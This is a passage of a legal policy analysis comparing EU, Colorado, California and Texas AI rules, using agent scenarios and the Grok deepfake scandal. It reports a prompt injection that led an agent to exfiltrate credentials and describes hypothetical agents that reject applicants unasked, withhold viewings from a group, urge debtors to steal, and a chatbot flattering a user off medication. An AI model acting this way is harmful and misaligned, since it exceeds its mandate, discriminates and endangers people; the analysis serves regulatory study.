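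Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) think this in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. They think it may set a high bar for providers, many of whom advertise their products for human resources or legal research. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not bind a court. They also give providers a reason to exclude hiring from every brochure and manual, because the agent then falls outside the high-risk rules even though its abilities have not changed.

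Uncertain cases are common even without agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in an expert-led study of 106 uses of AI, done before the Act was final, nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified. Agents add more such cases. An agent that reviews leases for a law firm may be an ordinary office tool until a lease ends up in court, when the agent might be doing something close to assessing evidence for a judge.

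### Five challenges

Gardhouse and colleagues look at agents that count as high-risk and also run on one of the most powerful models, and mostly set aside the problem of classifying agents. They examine performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. These agents are subject to the most rules, so any gaps that remain are likely to be larger for other agents.

Article 15 requires accuracy, consistency and robustness. Accuracy suits a system whose answers can be marked right or wrong, but there is no single correct way for an agent to divide a limited housing budget among applicants. A score for individual steps can also mislead. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Robustness, meaning steady behaviour in changing conditions, fits agents better, but the Act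 mostly equates it with backups and fail-safes for technical faults. An agent can fail without a technical fault. In Germany, researchers found that adaptive pricing algorithms at petrol stations raised margins at drivers' expense because of how the algorithms interacted.

Misuse can mean using an agent to do harm or taking over someone else's agent. In one test, instructions hidden on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out. Article 15 requires systems to resist outside manipulation, and its mention of inputs designed to cause a mistake arguably covers hidden instructions. But the weak points it lists are in data, models and inputs, and an attacker can instead lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. The Act's strictest duties against misuse fall on the companies that supply the most powerful models, and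 these companies cannot see how each customer has connected an agent to its own accounts.

Agents create a privacy problem when they move information between parts of a person's life. An agent that books a medical appointment may need to pass on the patient's history but not her bank balance, and it may have access to both. Under the AI Act, deployers must use the provider's information in the advance assessment that the GDPR requires. That works when an organisation knows which data it will process and why, but an organisation using an agent may find this out only as the work proceeds. Article 10 has the same limit, since it mainly governs the data that providers collect and test before release.

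By equity, Gardhouse and colleagues mean both who benefits from agents and whom agents treat unfairly. The Act's provisions on access are mostly voluntary, but its rules on fair treatment are binding. Those rules matter in hiring, where Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from past hiring data to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities. A bias check before release could find such a fault, but an agent that runs a whole recruitment process can choose different tools and criteria from one vacancy to the next, so a check in January may not reveal much about how it behaves in June. The rights impact assessment is done only once or occasionally, and private employers do not have to do it.

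Oversight is the hardest of the five, because people buy agents to avoid supervising each step. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and it can't recall an email or return money already spent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must specify oversight measures while deployers have no duty to carry them out. That reading is open to question, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. The Commission would still be prudent to state the duty outright, since the deployer decides which accounts an agent can access.

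### Responsibility split among several companies

An office agent may involve four companies. One trains the model, another builds the agent on it, a third supplies a tool such as a payment service, and the fourth uses the agent. The model company knows most about the agent's general weaknesses, and the firm using it knows most about its own accounts and customers. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", because each company has only part of the control and part of the knowledge. After an accident, it may be unclear whether the model, the tool or the permissions were at fault, and different companies may hold the records needed to find out.

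The Act deals with this mainly by requiring companies to pass information down the supply chain. Model companies must tell those who build on their models what the models can and cannot do, although they can meet much of that duty with general warnings. Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, hand over documentation and describe known failures. Under the Omnibus, it is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore use the same wording to keep its agent off the high-risk list and to refuse help to a customer who puts the agent to a high-risk use.

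Suppliers of tools have few duties under the Act, but the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with them that covers information and technical access. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will be enough, but the Omnibus added fines for breaking these duties on agreements and cooperation, which gives companies a stronger reason to comply. Free open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, and agents may use many of them.

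Supervision of agents is also split under the Omnibus. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company made both the agent and its model, and national authorities supervise most others. Few of these bodies have many staff who can test agents. In late 2025 the AI Office had about 125 staff, spread over six units with very different jobs, while METR, an independent organisation that works almost entirely on testing what advanced agents can do, had about 30.

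### An office agent ranks job applicants

The firm with 300 employees kept its office agent after the health plan affair. It is now March 2028, so the high-risk rules apply, and the firm bought a new version of the agent last month. The office manager tells the agent to get the shared inbox below 50 messages by Friday. The inbox includes 180 applications for a job as a production planner. Although nobody asked for a ranking, the agent scores each applicant out of 100, leaves the top 15 in the inbox and archives the other 165 with a polite reply that the firm will be in touch. It takes off ten points for every gap in employment longer than six months, which lowers the scores of most applicants returning from parental leave. The manager interviews six of the 15 and hires one.

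The agent filtered applications and evaluated candidates, which are both Annex III uses, and the manager's interviews do not change that. Scoring people from their CVs is almost certainly profiling, which rules out the exception for minor tasks. But Annex III covers the uses the provider intends, so whether the agent counts as high-risk depends on how the provider described its product.

If the vendor advertised an agent that handles everything in the inbox "from invoices to hiring", the agent was high-risk from the day of sale. The vendor should have tested the agent's ranking for bias, and a competent test would probably have exposed the penalty for parental leave. The firm should have put a trained person in charge of the agent and told the applicants it was being used. Under Article 86, the rejected applicants could ask the firm to explain the agent's role in the decision.

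Now suppose the vendor excluded recruitment in every manual, contract and advertisement. Under the draft guidelines, the agent is not high-risk. The firm might have become the provider by changing the agent's purpose, but the manager only asked for a smaller inbox, which is hardly a change of purpose. Nobody had any high-risk duties for this vacancy. If the manager likes the scores and uses the agent for the next vacancy, the firm will find it much harder to deny that it changed the agent's purpose. It has probably become the provider of a recruitment system and must document and test software whose workings it cannot see, and the vendor does not have to help.

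The 165 rejected applicants are better off under older EU law. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on the software's intended use, and the regulation's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. No human read their applications, so they could argue that the software alone had rejected them. EU law against sex discrimination also applies, whether or not the software is on the AI Act's high-risk list. But an applicant has to suspect something before she can use either law, and all she has is an email that promises a reply. If she does sue, there may be no complete record of the scores, because the AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems.

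The vendor could easily have prevented this by programming the agent to leave any message with a CV attached for a person to handle. The draft guidelines call for the vendor to exclude recruitment clearly and consistently in its documents, which it did, but they do not require it to block such messages.

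## Colorado's AI law of 2024 and its replacement of 2026

Colorado has passed two laws on software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. The 2024 law was largely harm-based and required companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems did not discriminate. In May 2026, before that law had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a largely rights-based one that mainly gives rejected people information and a chance to object. State senator Robert Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both.

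### A duty to look for discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) names "algorithmic discrimination" as the harm, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic such as race, age, disability or limited English. Including "impact" widens the rule considerably, because a tool that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate if its results unlawfully disadvantage one race.

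The duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that, in use, made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected someone's access to education, work, financial services, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the terms they got. The EU uses the same label but classifies a system by the purpose its maker intended.

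Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination that they knew of or could reasonably foresee. A deployer had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. It also had to check at least once a year that each system was not discriminating. A developer that found its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew was using the system. A company that met these requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

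The 2024 law also gave individuals rights. A deployer had to tell people in advance that it was using a high-risk system. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to state the main reasons and let them correct their data and appeal. Most of the rights in the 2026 law therefore existed already, and the new law mostly removed provisions.

### What the 2026 law keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the 2024 law's duty of care, risk programme, assessments, yearly checks and reports to the attorney general. It applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the technology's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

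If a manager looks at a score for every applicant but always ignores it, the system that produced the score could still be high-risk under the 2024 law, because the score only had to be capable of altering the outcome. The 2026 law would not cover the system, because the score does not affect the decision. But the 2026 law is broader in the technology it covers, which includes almost any computation on personal data, even a simple points formula, whereas the 2024 law covered only AI systems.

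Before using such technology, a deployer must give notice, which can be a prominent sign or link. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain how to ask for the name, version and maker of the tool and the kinds and sources of personal data used. The person can then have factual errors corrected and request human review.

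The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the tool's output. But the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The replacement also drops the 2024 law's explicit duty to state the main reasons for a decision. A refused applicant learns that a tool played a part and what sort of data went into it, which is less than the Court of Justice of the EU held that CK could demand from Dun & Bradstreet.

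| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High-risk" AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, with yearly assessment and review | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| After a refusal | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the technology's role within 30 days, correction of data but not scores, human review where commercially reasonable |
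| Enforcement | Attorney general only, up to $20,000 per violation | The same, with 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |
| Dates | Due 1 February 2026, postponed to 30 June 2026, never took effect | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |

The $20,000 figure comes from JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and it also applies to the 2026 law because both laws rely on the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can skip the 60 days if a company broke the 2026 law knowingly or repeatedly. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to find violations. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming that overseeing the state's landlords, lenders and employers would take an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week.

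### Why the legislature replaced it

The 2024 law had few firm defenders among the officials responsible for it. Governor Jared Polis signed it but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* recounts that he and Attorney General Phil Weiser warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. Technology companies complained about cost, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports widespread concern in the industry that firms would avoid doing business in the state.

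The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have kept the 2024 law but limited "algorithmic discrimination" to breaches of existing discrimination law. The bill failed, and a special session in August 2025 only postponed the 2024 law's start date. That autumn, Polis set up the Colorado AI Policy Work Group. Its March 2026 draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), proposed repealing and replacing the 2024 provisions, and the final law developed from that draft.

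Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's as "excessive State regulation". On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and on 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

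Three days later a court suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

The working group had drafted the repeal before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the basic design of the 2026 law. It probably explains why a legislature that had failed to agree for two years needed only two weeks to agree. The influence of the executive order is harder to judge, because the group was already at work when Trump issued it.

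### The lawsuit goes on

xAI brought six constitutional claims against the 2024 law. It argued that developing an AI model is a form of expression, and that the state was forcing it to alter its training data and instructions to suit official views. It also attacked an exemption that allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department went further and argued that the duty of care was itself discriminatory. A company that might be liable for disparities would, on this view, adjust its system by demographic group until the disparities disappeared.

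The 2026 law contains neither the duty nor the exemption, but the case is still open. The order of 27 April, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any law that replaced the 2024 law in the same legislative session. Under the order, the attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. As of 16 November 2026, the docket showed neither a request nor a ruling.

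If the attorney general adopted the rules on 18 December, xAI would have until 15 January to file. A judge who took ten weeks to decide would rule on 26 March. The attorney general could then not act against a landlord for ignoring the new law from 1 January until 9 April, even if xAI lost. The order does not stop rejected applicants from suing for discrimination under older laws.

xAI has lost similar requests elsewhere. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). In September another refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI that makes fake nude images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The California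 case is the better guide, because Colorado's 2026 law also consists largely of disclosure duties. It is only a rough one, since xAI has yet to set out its objections to the new law.

### Arguments over the exchange

Supporters of the change argue first that complying with the 2024 law would have been costly. Deployers would have had to assess their systems every year, even those that had never caused trouble, and guess what a court would later consider "reasonable care". Supporters can also point out that discrimination by software was illegal before 2024 and still is. The 2026 law confirms that both developers and deployers can face claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws. It requires courts to divide the fault between them and generally voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination.

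The Justice Department's argument has some merit, because a company must compare results by group to find out whether a tool discriminates. But a company can measure a disparity without adjusting scores to hide it, and can often remove the cause in a way that treats all applicants alike.

For the other side, the most important loss is the yearly check, the only provision that required anyone to examine how a system treated whole groups. Rights that each person must exercise alone are a poor substitute, and Kaminski makes the same point about individual lawsuits. Consumer groups are now trying to regain some protections through the attorney general's rules. At a hearing in October 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC, joined by the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked for stronger rules.

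Business groups want weaker rules that take effect later. According to Byte Back (2026), the August 2026 draft extends duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain and sets detailed standards for "materially influences" and for human review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that a revised draft still goes beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered only a statement that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replies that the statement is not binding, and he is right. The statement should worry tenants too, since most violations caused by faulty software are neither egregious nor intentional.

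### A tenant-screening tool rejects a whole group

A company manages 14 apartment buildings around Denver and receives 3,000 rental applications a year. It uses a screening tool that searches eviction records and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and its staff reject anyone who scores below 60. The tool matches records by surname and first initial, so an M. Garcia who has always paid her rent is assigned the evictions of other people named M. Garcia. The company rejects 160 (80%) of the 200 applicants with the most common Latino surnames and 420 (15%) of the other 2,800.

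Under the 2024 law, the company should have found the pattern in its yearly check. It may not record ethnicity, but it could sort past applicants by surname or send the tool test applications that differ only in the name. Either method would reveal the gap of 80% against 15% within a day or two. The company would then have to act, and once it sent the developer a credible report, the developer would have to warn the attorney general and its other known customers, including landlords in other cities. The fix is to match on date of birth too, which requires no adjustment by ethnicity.

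This depends on a company searching thoroughly for a fault it would rather not find. It could test only for age and disability bias, then file the assessment. Even a diligent check might come eleven months after the first wrongful rejection.

Under the 2026 law, 160 people receive a letter stating that a screening tool contributed to the decision. Most will apply elsewhere because they need somewhere to live. If one in 20 follows up, eight people find an eviction on their record from a town where they have never lived, and have it removed. A staff member then reconsiders their applications, but someone else has probably rented the flats by then. The law does not require the company to compare the eight complaints or pass them to the developer, which continues to sell the same tool.

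Someone else would have to find the pattern, perhaps a tenants' group that collects the letters or a lawyer who notices the surnames. The letters would help, because applicants can ask for the tool's name and version, and the company must keep records for three years. The attorney general could also pursue the case if enough people complained. In September 2026 the attorney general announced a settlement with two property companies accused of screening out tenants in violation of a Colorado law on criminal histories.

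Correction helps here only because the data are wrong. A tool might instead use accurate records but count a short US rental history against applicants, which would exclude many recent immigrants. They would have no factual error to correct, and their best hope would be a reviewer willing to disregard the score.

Under the 2026 law, anyone refused gets a letter, whatever the reason, so the letters can reveal unfairness that legislators never thought of. The 2024 law's yearly check covered only protected characteristics. If the tool rejected everyone who had once lived in a trailer park, neither law would require the company to look for the pattern, though both would let a rejected applicant ask questions. Both laws cover only decisions about individuals, not catastrophic failures, which other states address in their laws on frontier models.

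### When an agent turns people away

Now the company replaces the score with an AI agent and tells it to fill the empty flats by the first of the month. The agent answers enquiries and books viewings. It learns that applicants with eviction matches take longer to approve, so it stops offering them viewings. M. Garcia never receives a rejection, only a reply that no times are available.

The 2024 law would have dealt with this fairly well. It exempted chatbots in general, but not one that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A yearly check of who obtained flats might also have exposed the gap, as long as it counted people who enquired but never applied.

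The 2026 law is less certain to apply. It treats an "action" about a person as a possible consequential decision, so it can cover what AI agents do. The company could argue that booking viewings is routine scheduling, but that exception does not cover scheduling that materially influences who is selected, and few people rent a flat without a viewing.

The company has a better argument under the exemption for technology that communicates with consumers to inform them or answer their questions. The exemption applies if nobody intended, marketed or configured the technology for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. Here the agent began choosing tenants without being told to, so the company could claim an exemption that it could not claim if it had bought a simple scoring tool. A court might well find that an agent told to fill flats has a purpose beyond answering questions.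 If the court rejected the exemption, the company would have 30 days to explain a decision it did not know the agent had made.

The attorney general can clarify the law through rules, and could state that withholding a viewing counts as a consequential decision when software does it. The company would still need a log of the agent's actions to discover that a viewing had been withheld.

### California's narrower trigger

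California approved its rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), and they also start to apply on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that their thresholds differ greatly from Colorado's. Colorado has no minimum business size, while California covers only businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, hold data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

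California's rules also apply only where software replaces human decision-making or comes close to it, which puts them closer to Article 22 of the GDPR. They do not cover a business if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. People the rules do cover get more protection than in Colorado. A business must usually let them opt out and use another process, or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, though some hiring and admissions tools are exempt. It must also analyse the risks before using personal information in a new high-risk way, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Colorado dropped its own version of this requirement in 2026.

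If the Denver company were a large landlord in Los Angeles, M. Garcia's rights would depend on how its staff used the score. If they rejected everyone below 60 without opening the file, there would be no real human involvement, so she could opt out or appeal. If they read each file and still believed the eviction record, California's rules on automated decisions would not apply, but Colorado's 2026 law would still entitle her to a letter.

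## Lists of banned uses in the EU and Texas

A ban is the simplest kind of harm-based rule, prohibiting a practice however carefully it is done. Colorado's 2026 law, by contrast, lets a landlord use almost any software to reject tenants, as long as the landlord tells them afterwards. The EU has had a list of banned AI practices since February 2025 and Texas since January 2026, and China has a list of content that AI services may not generate.

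### The EU's original eight bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices. Two of them involve distorting people's behaviour. The first ban covers selling or using AI systems that do this through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that do it by exploiting a weakness that comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

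The Act bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city would be doing this if it moved a family down the housing list because of unpaid library fines. The Act also bans software that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime.

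The remaining four bans concern faces and bodies. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. They may not infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not sort people by biometric data to guess traits such as religion or sexual orientation. Police may not run live facial recognition in public places, except in a few cases, such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

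The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A website with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of at most €140,000, although a regulator can also order it off the market.

There is little enforcement to judge the original bans by. They took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission published draft guidelines on what they mean, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that enforce them, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* noted, and fines became available on the same date. No Article 5 case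 has yet become a landmark as CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet did for the GDPR. A ban can also work without fines if companies drop a product or never build it, but nobody counts those decisions.

### From the Grok scandal to a new ban

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, its list of banned uses did not include tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The harm was already known, since an app called DeepNude had turned photos of women into fake nudes in 2019. The Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her.

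Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would undress people in ordinary photos on request. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the start of the scandal to January 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) places it in late 2025 and early 2026 and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors.

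The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI contained no such ban. According to Cuatrecasas, the ban dates to March 2026, when the Council and the European Parliament each added a version to their negotiating positions. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records, and adopted the regulation on 8 July. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

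That is eleven months from the first week of January. The Council and Parliament took up the idea after about two months and adopted it four months later, and companies then had five months to add safeguards. This was fast by EU standards, since the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to adoption. It was fast partly because a bill amending the Act happened to be under negotiation when the scandal broke. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III by itself, within limits, but only new legislation can add a ban to Article 5.

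### What regulators did in the meantime

Regulators relied on laws about online platforms. In the UK, the media regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia also took action, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

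The EU used its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had assessed and reduced these risks before adding Grok's functions to its service. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-made content on Grok. In December, Vergnolle still treated the EU case as an open test and asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

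For X, enforcement looks like the better answer, because the Digital Services Act already covered it, but enforcement doesn't help much with small websites that only undress people in images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in sexual deepfakes or otherwise linked to them. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 had pages that offered AI image tools next to their biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues argue that EU rules applied only after the harm was done, relied on victims to report it, and put the strongest duties on large platforms when most of the images were on small sites, often offshore.

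### How the new ban works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The ban does not cover cartoons or edits such as brightening an existing nude photo. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

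A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose. It can also break the ban with a general tool such as Grok if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can get such images repeatedly, in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen and without significant technical modification. The regulation's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

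The European Union lists a system's "capabilities" among the things that can make the outcome foreseeable. Its list of banned uses therefore now contains a capability-based element, which depends on whether a system of any size can do one particular thing. Providers have to test their systems to find out.

Deployers, by contrast, break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so someone who asks for a holiday photo and gets a nude image has not violated Article 5.

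According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans, and people can also go directly to court. The AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, so it would handle Grok on X. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. As with the original list, the guidelines were not published before the ban took effect.

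On the same morning, nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most relied on users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo had consented. Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, and six returned a nude for free.

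The test's unavoidable weakness is that the picture showed nobody real, so making a nude from it was not a violation. Using a real person's photo without consent would cause the harm the researchers were investigating, and with consent the nude would be lawful. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with donated images. Blocking the sites may not be enough. At least two of them sent photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, so an operator who loses one site can set up another with the same model.

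### What Texas has to prove

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Grok images were spreading. An earlier Texas bill resembled Colorado's 2024 law, but the version that passed is mostly a list of bans, nearly all of which depend on what the company or public body intended.

| Banned practice | Who it binds | What the state must prove |
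|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Anyone who develops or deploys AI | That they intentionally aimed at this |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected group | Same, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate; unequal results alone are not enough |
| Violating constitutional rights | Same | That this was the sole intent |
| Child sexual abuse material and illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone who develops or distributes AI | That producing or distributing them was the sole intent |
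| Social scoring | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data without consent, where this violates their rights | Government bodies | That this was the purpose |

Texas listed sexual deepfakes as a banned use eleven months before the EU's ban applied, but the Texas ban would almost certainly not have covered Grok. It applies only when making deepfakes is the sole intent behind a system, and Grok also answers questions and writes code. The Texas ban fits small sites that exist only to digitally undress people. The EU's ban covers both Grok and these sites, because a provider can break it by leaving out safeguards.

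Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas act. A company first gets 60 days to fix a violation and pays no penalty if it does. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed but didn't, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be fixed.

There is a reasonable case for requiring intent. People can misuse almost any general tool, and a developer held responsible for every misuse might release nothing useful or block a great deal of lawful speech to be safe. Most people would also see a difference between a company that builds a chatbot to push people towards suicide and one whose chatbot does so despite the company's efforts to prevent it. The weakness is that companies rarely set out to do such things, and the harms that worry regulators mostly come from companies that wanted something else, usually growth.

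Proof of a company's aim would have to come from inside the company. The attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, its training data and how the company monitors it. The most useful evidence would be instructions to the model or messages between staff. If a company's tests show that its chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the company releases it to users who have two million conversations a month, it can expect about 200 such conversations a month. The Texas ban would not cover this release, because it requires the company to aim at the harm, and knowing that the harm will happen is not enough.

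### When an agent chose the act

Intent is even harder to prove when an AI agent chooses how to reach a goal. Suppose a debt collector in Houston gives an agent a list of 8,000 debtors and tells it to raise repayments while staying polite. The agent tries different messages and keeps the ones that work. It learns that some shop workers pay within days if it suggests "borrowing" from the till until payday, so it sends that suggestion to 90 of them. Eleven take the money, and four lose their jobs.

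The logs show that the agent encouraged people to commit a crime. But HB 149 applies to persons, and the collector's aim was to get repayments. The instruction to stay polite helps the collector's defence. The agent's records may read like a plan ("cash-handling jobs respond well"), but they describe a strategy that no employee chose or saw. The law has long held employers responsible for some wrongs their employees commit, and a court could try to extend that principle to AI agents. It would first have to decide that software can intend something on a company's behalf, and nothing in HB 149 suggests that it can.

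The case changes if a manager learns in March what the agent is sending and leaves it running until June because repayments are up. A court could infer intent from that choice. A company that never reads the logs would therefore be legally safer than one that reads them and delays stopping the agent. HB 149 partly corrects this by protecting companies that discover a violation through their own testing or through reviews that follow a recognised risk framework. This gives companies a reason to check, but those that don't can still claim they didn't know.

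The same case would be easier to bring under EU law. The ban on exploiting someone's social or economic situation applies if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble confirms that nobody has to intend the harm. The collector would instead dispute whether ordinary debt is a situation the ban covers.

### Clear lists or flexible ones

The case for lists is that they are easy to understand and quick to enforce. A regulator who finds a company scraping facial images to build a database does not have to estimate how likely the harm is or weigh it against the benefits, because legislators have already done so. Companies can also learn that the practice is banned without a compliance department. The bans also took effect sooner than the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed to late 2027 and 2028.

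This holds for the narrow items on the list, but less so for the new image ban, which requires someone to decide what safeguards are reasonable and adequate for each system. That is close to the risk assessment that lists were supposed to avoid, although the regulator has to consider only one kind of harm.

Critics object that a list of bans looks backwards, and the tools for faking photos of people are an example. Legislators listed the abuses they had in mind, left out this one although it had existed for years, and added it after thousands of people had suffered it. Defenders of Article 5 reply that its clauses on manipulation and exploitation are broad bans that name no technology or industry, so a court can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. But these clauses could hardly have stopped the image tools, because both require that the AI system distort somebody's behaviour, and a tool can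 fake a photo of a woman without affecting anything she does.

A chatbot that flatters its users is a fairer test. A woman with bipolar disorder tells a companion chatbot that she feels well and wants to stop taking her lithium. The chatbot praises her for trusting herself. She stops, and three weeks later she is in hospital with a relapse. That is surely significant harm, so any dispute would be about whether the other conditions are met.

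Under the manipulation clause, a regulator would have to show that the technique was subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The company would reply that it had only trained the model on users' ratings, and that users rate agreement highly. The exploitation clause does not contain the word "purposefully", and a serious mental illness can count as a disability. But the regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited the user's illness, which is easier if it remembered her diagnosis and used it to keep her talking. The regulator would also have to show that the chatbot changed what she did, even though she had raised the idea herself.

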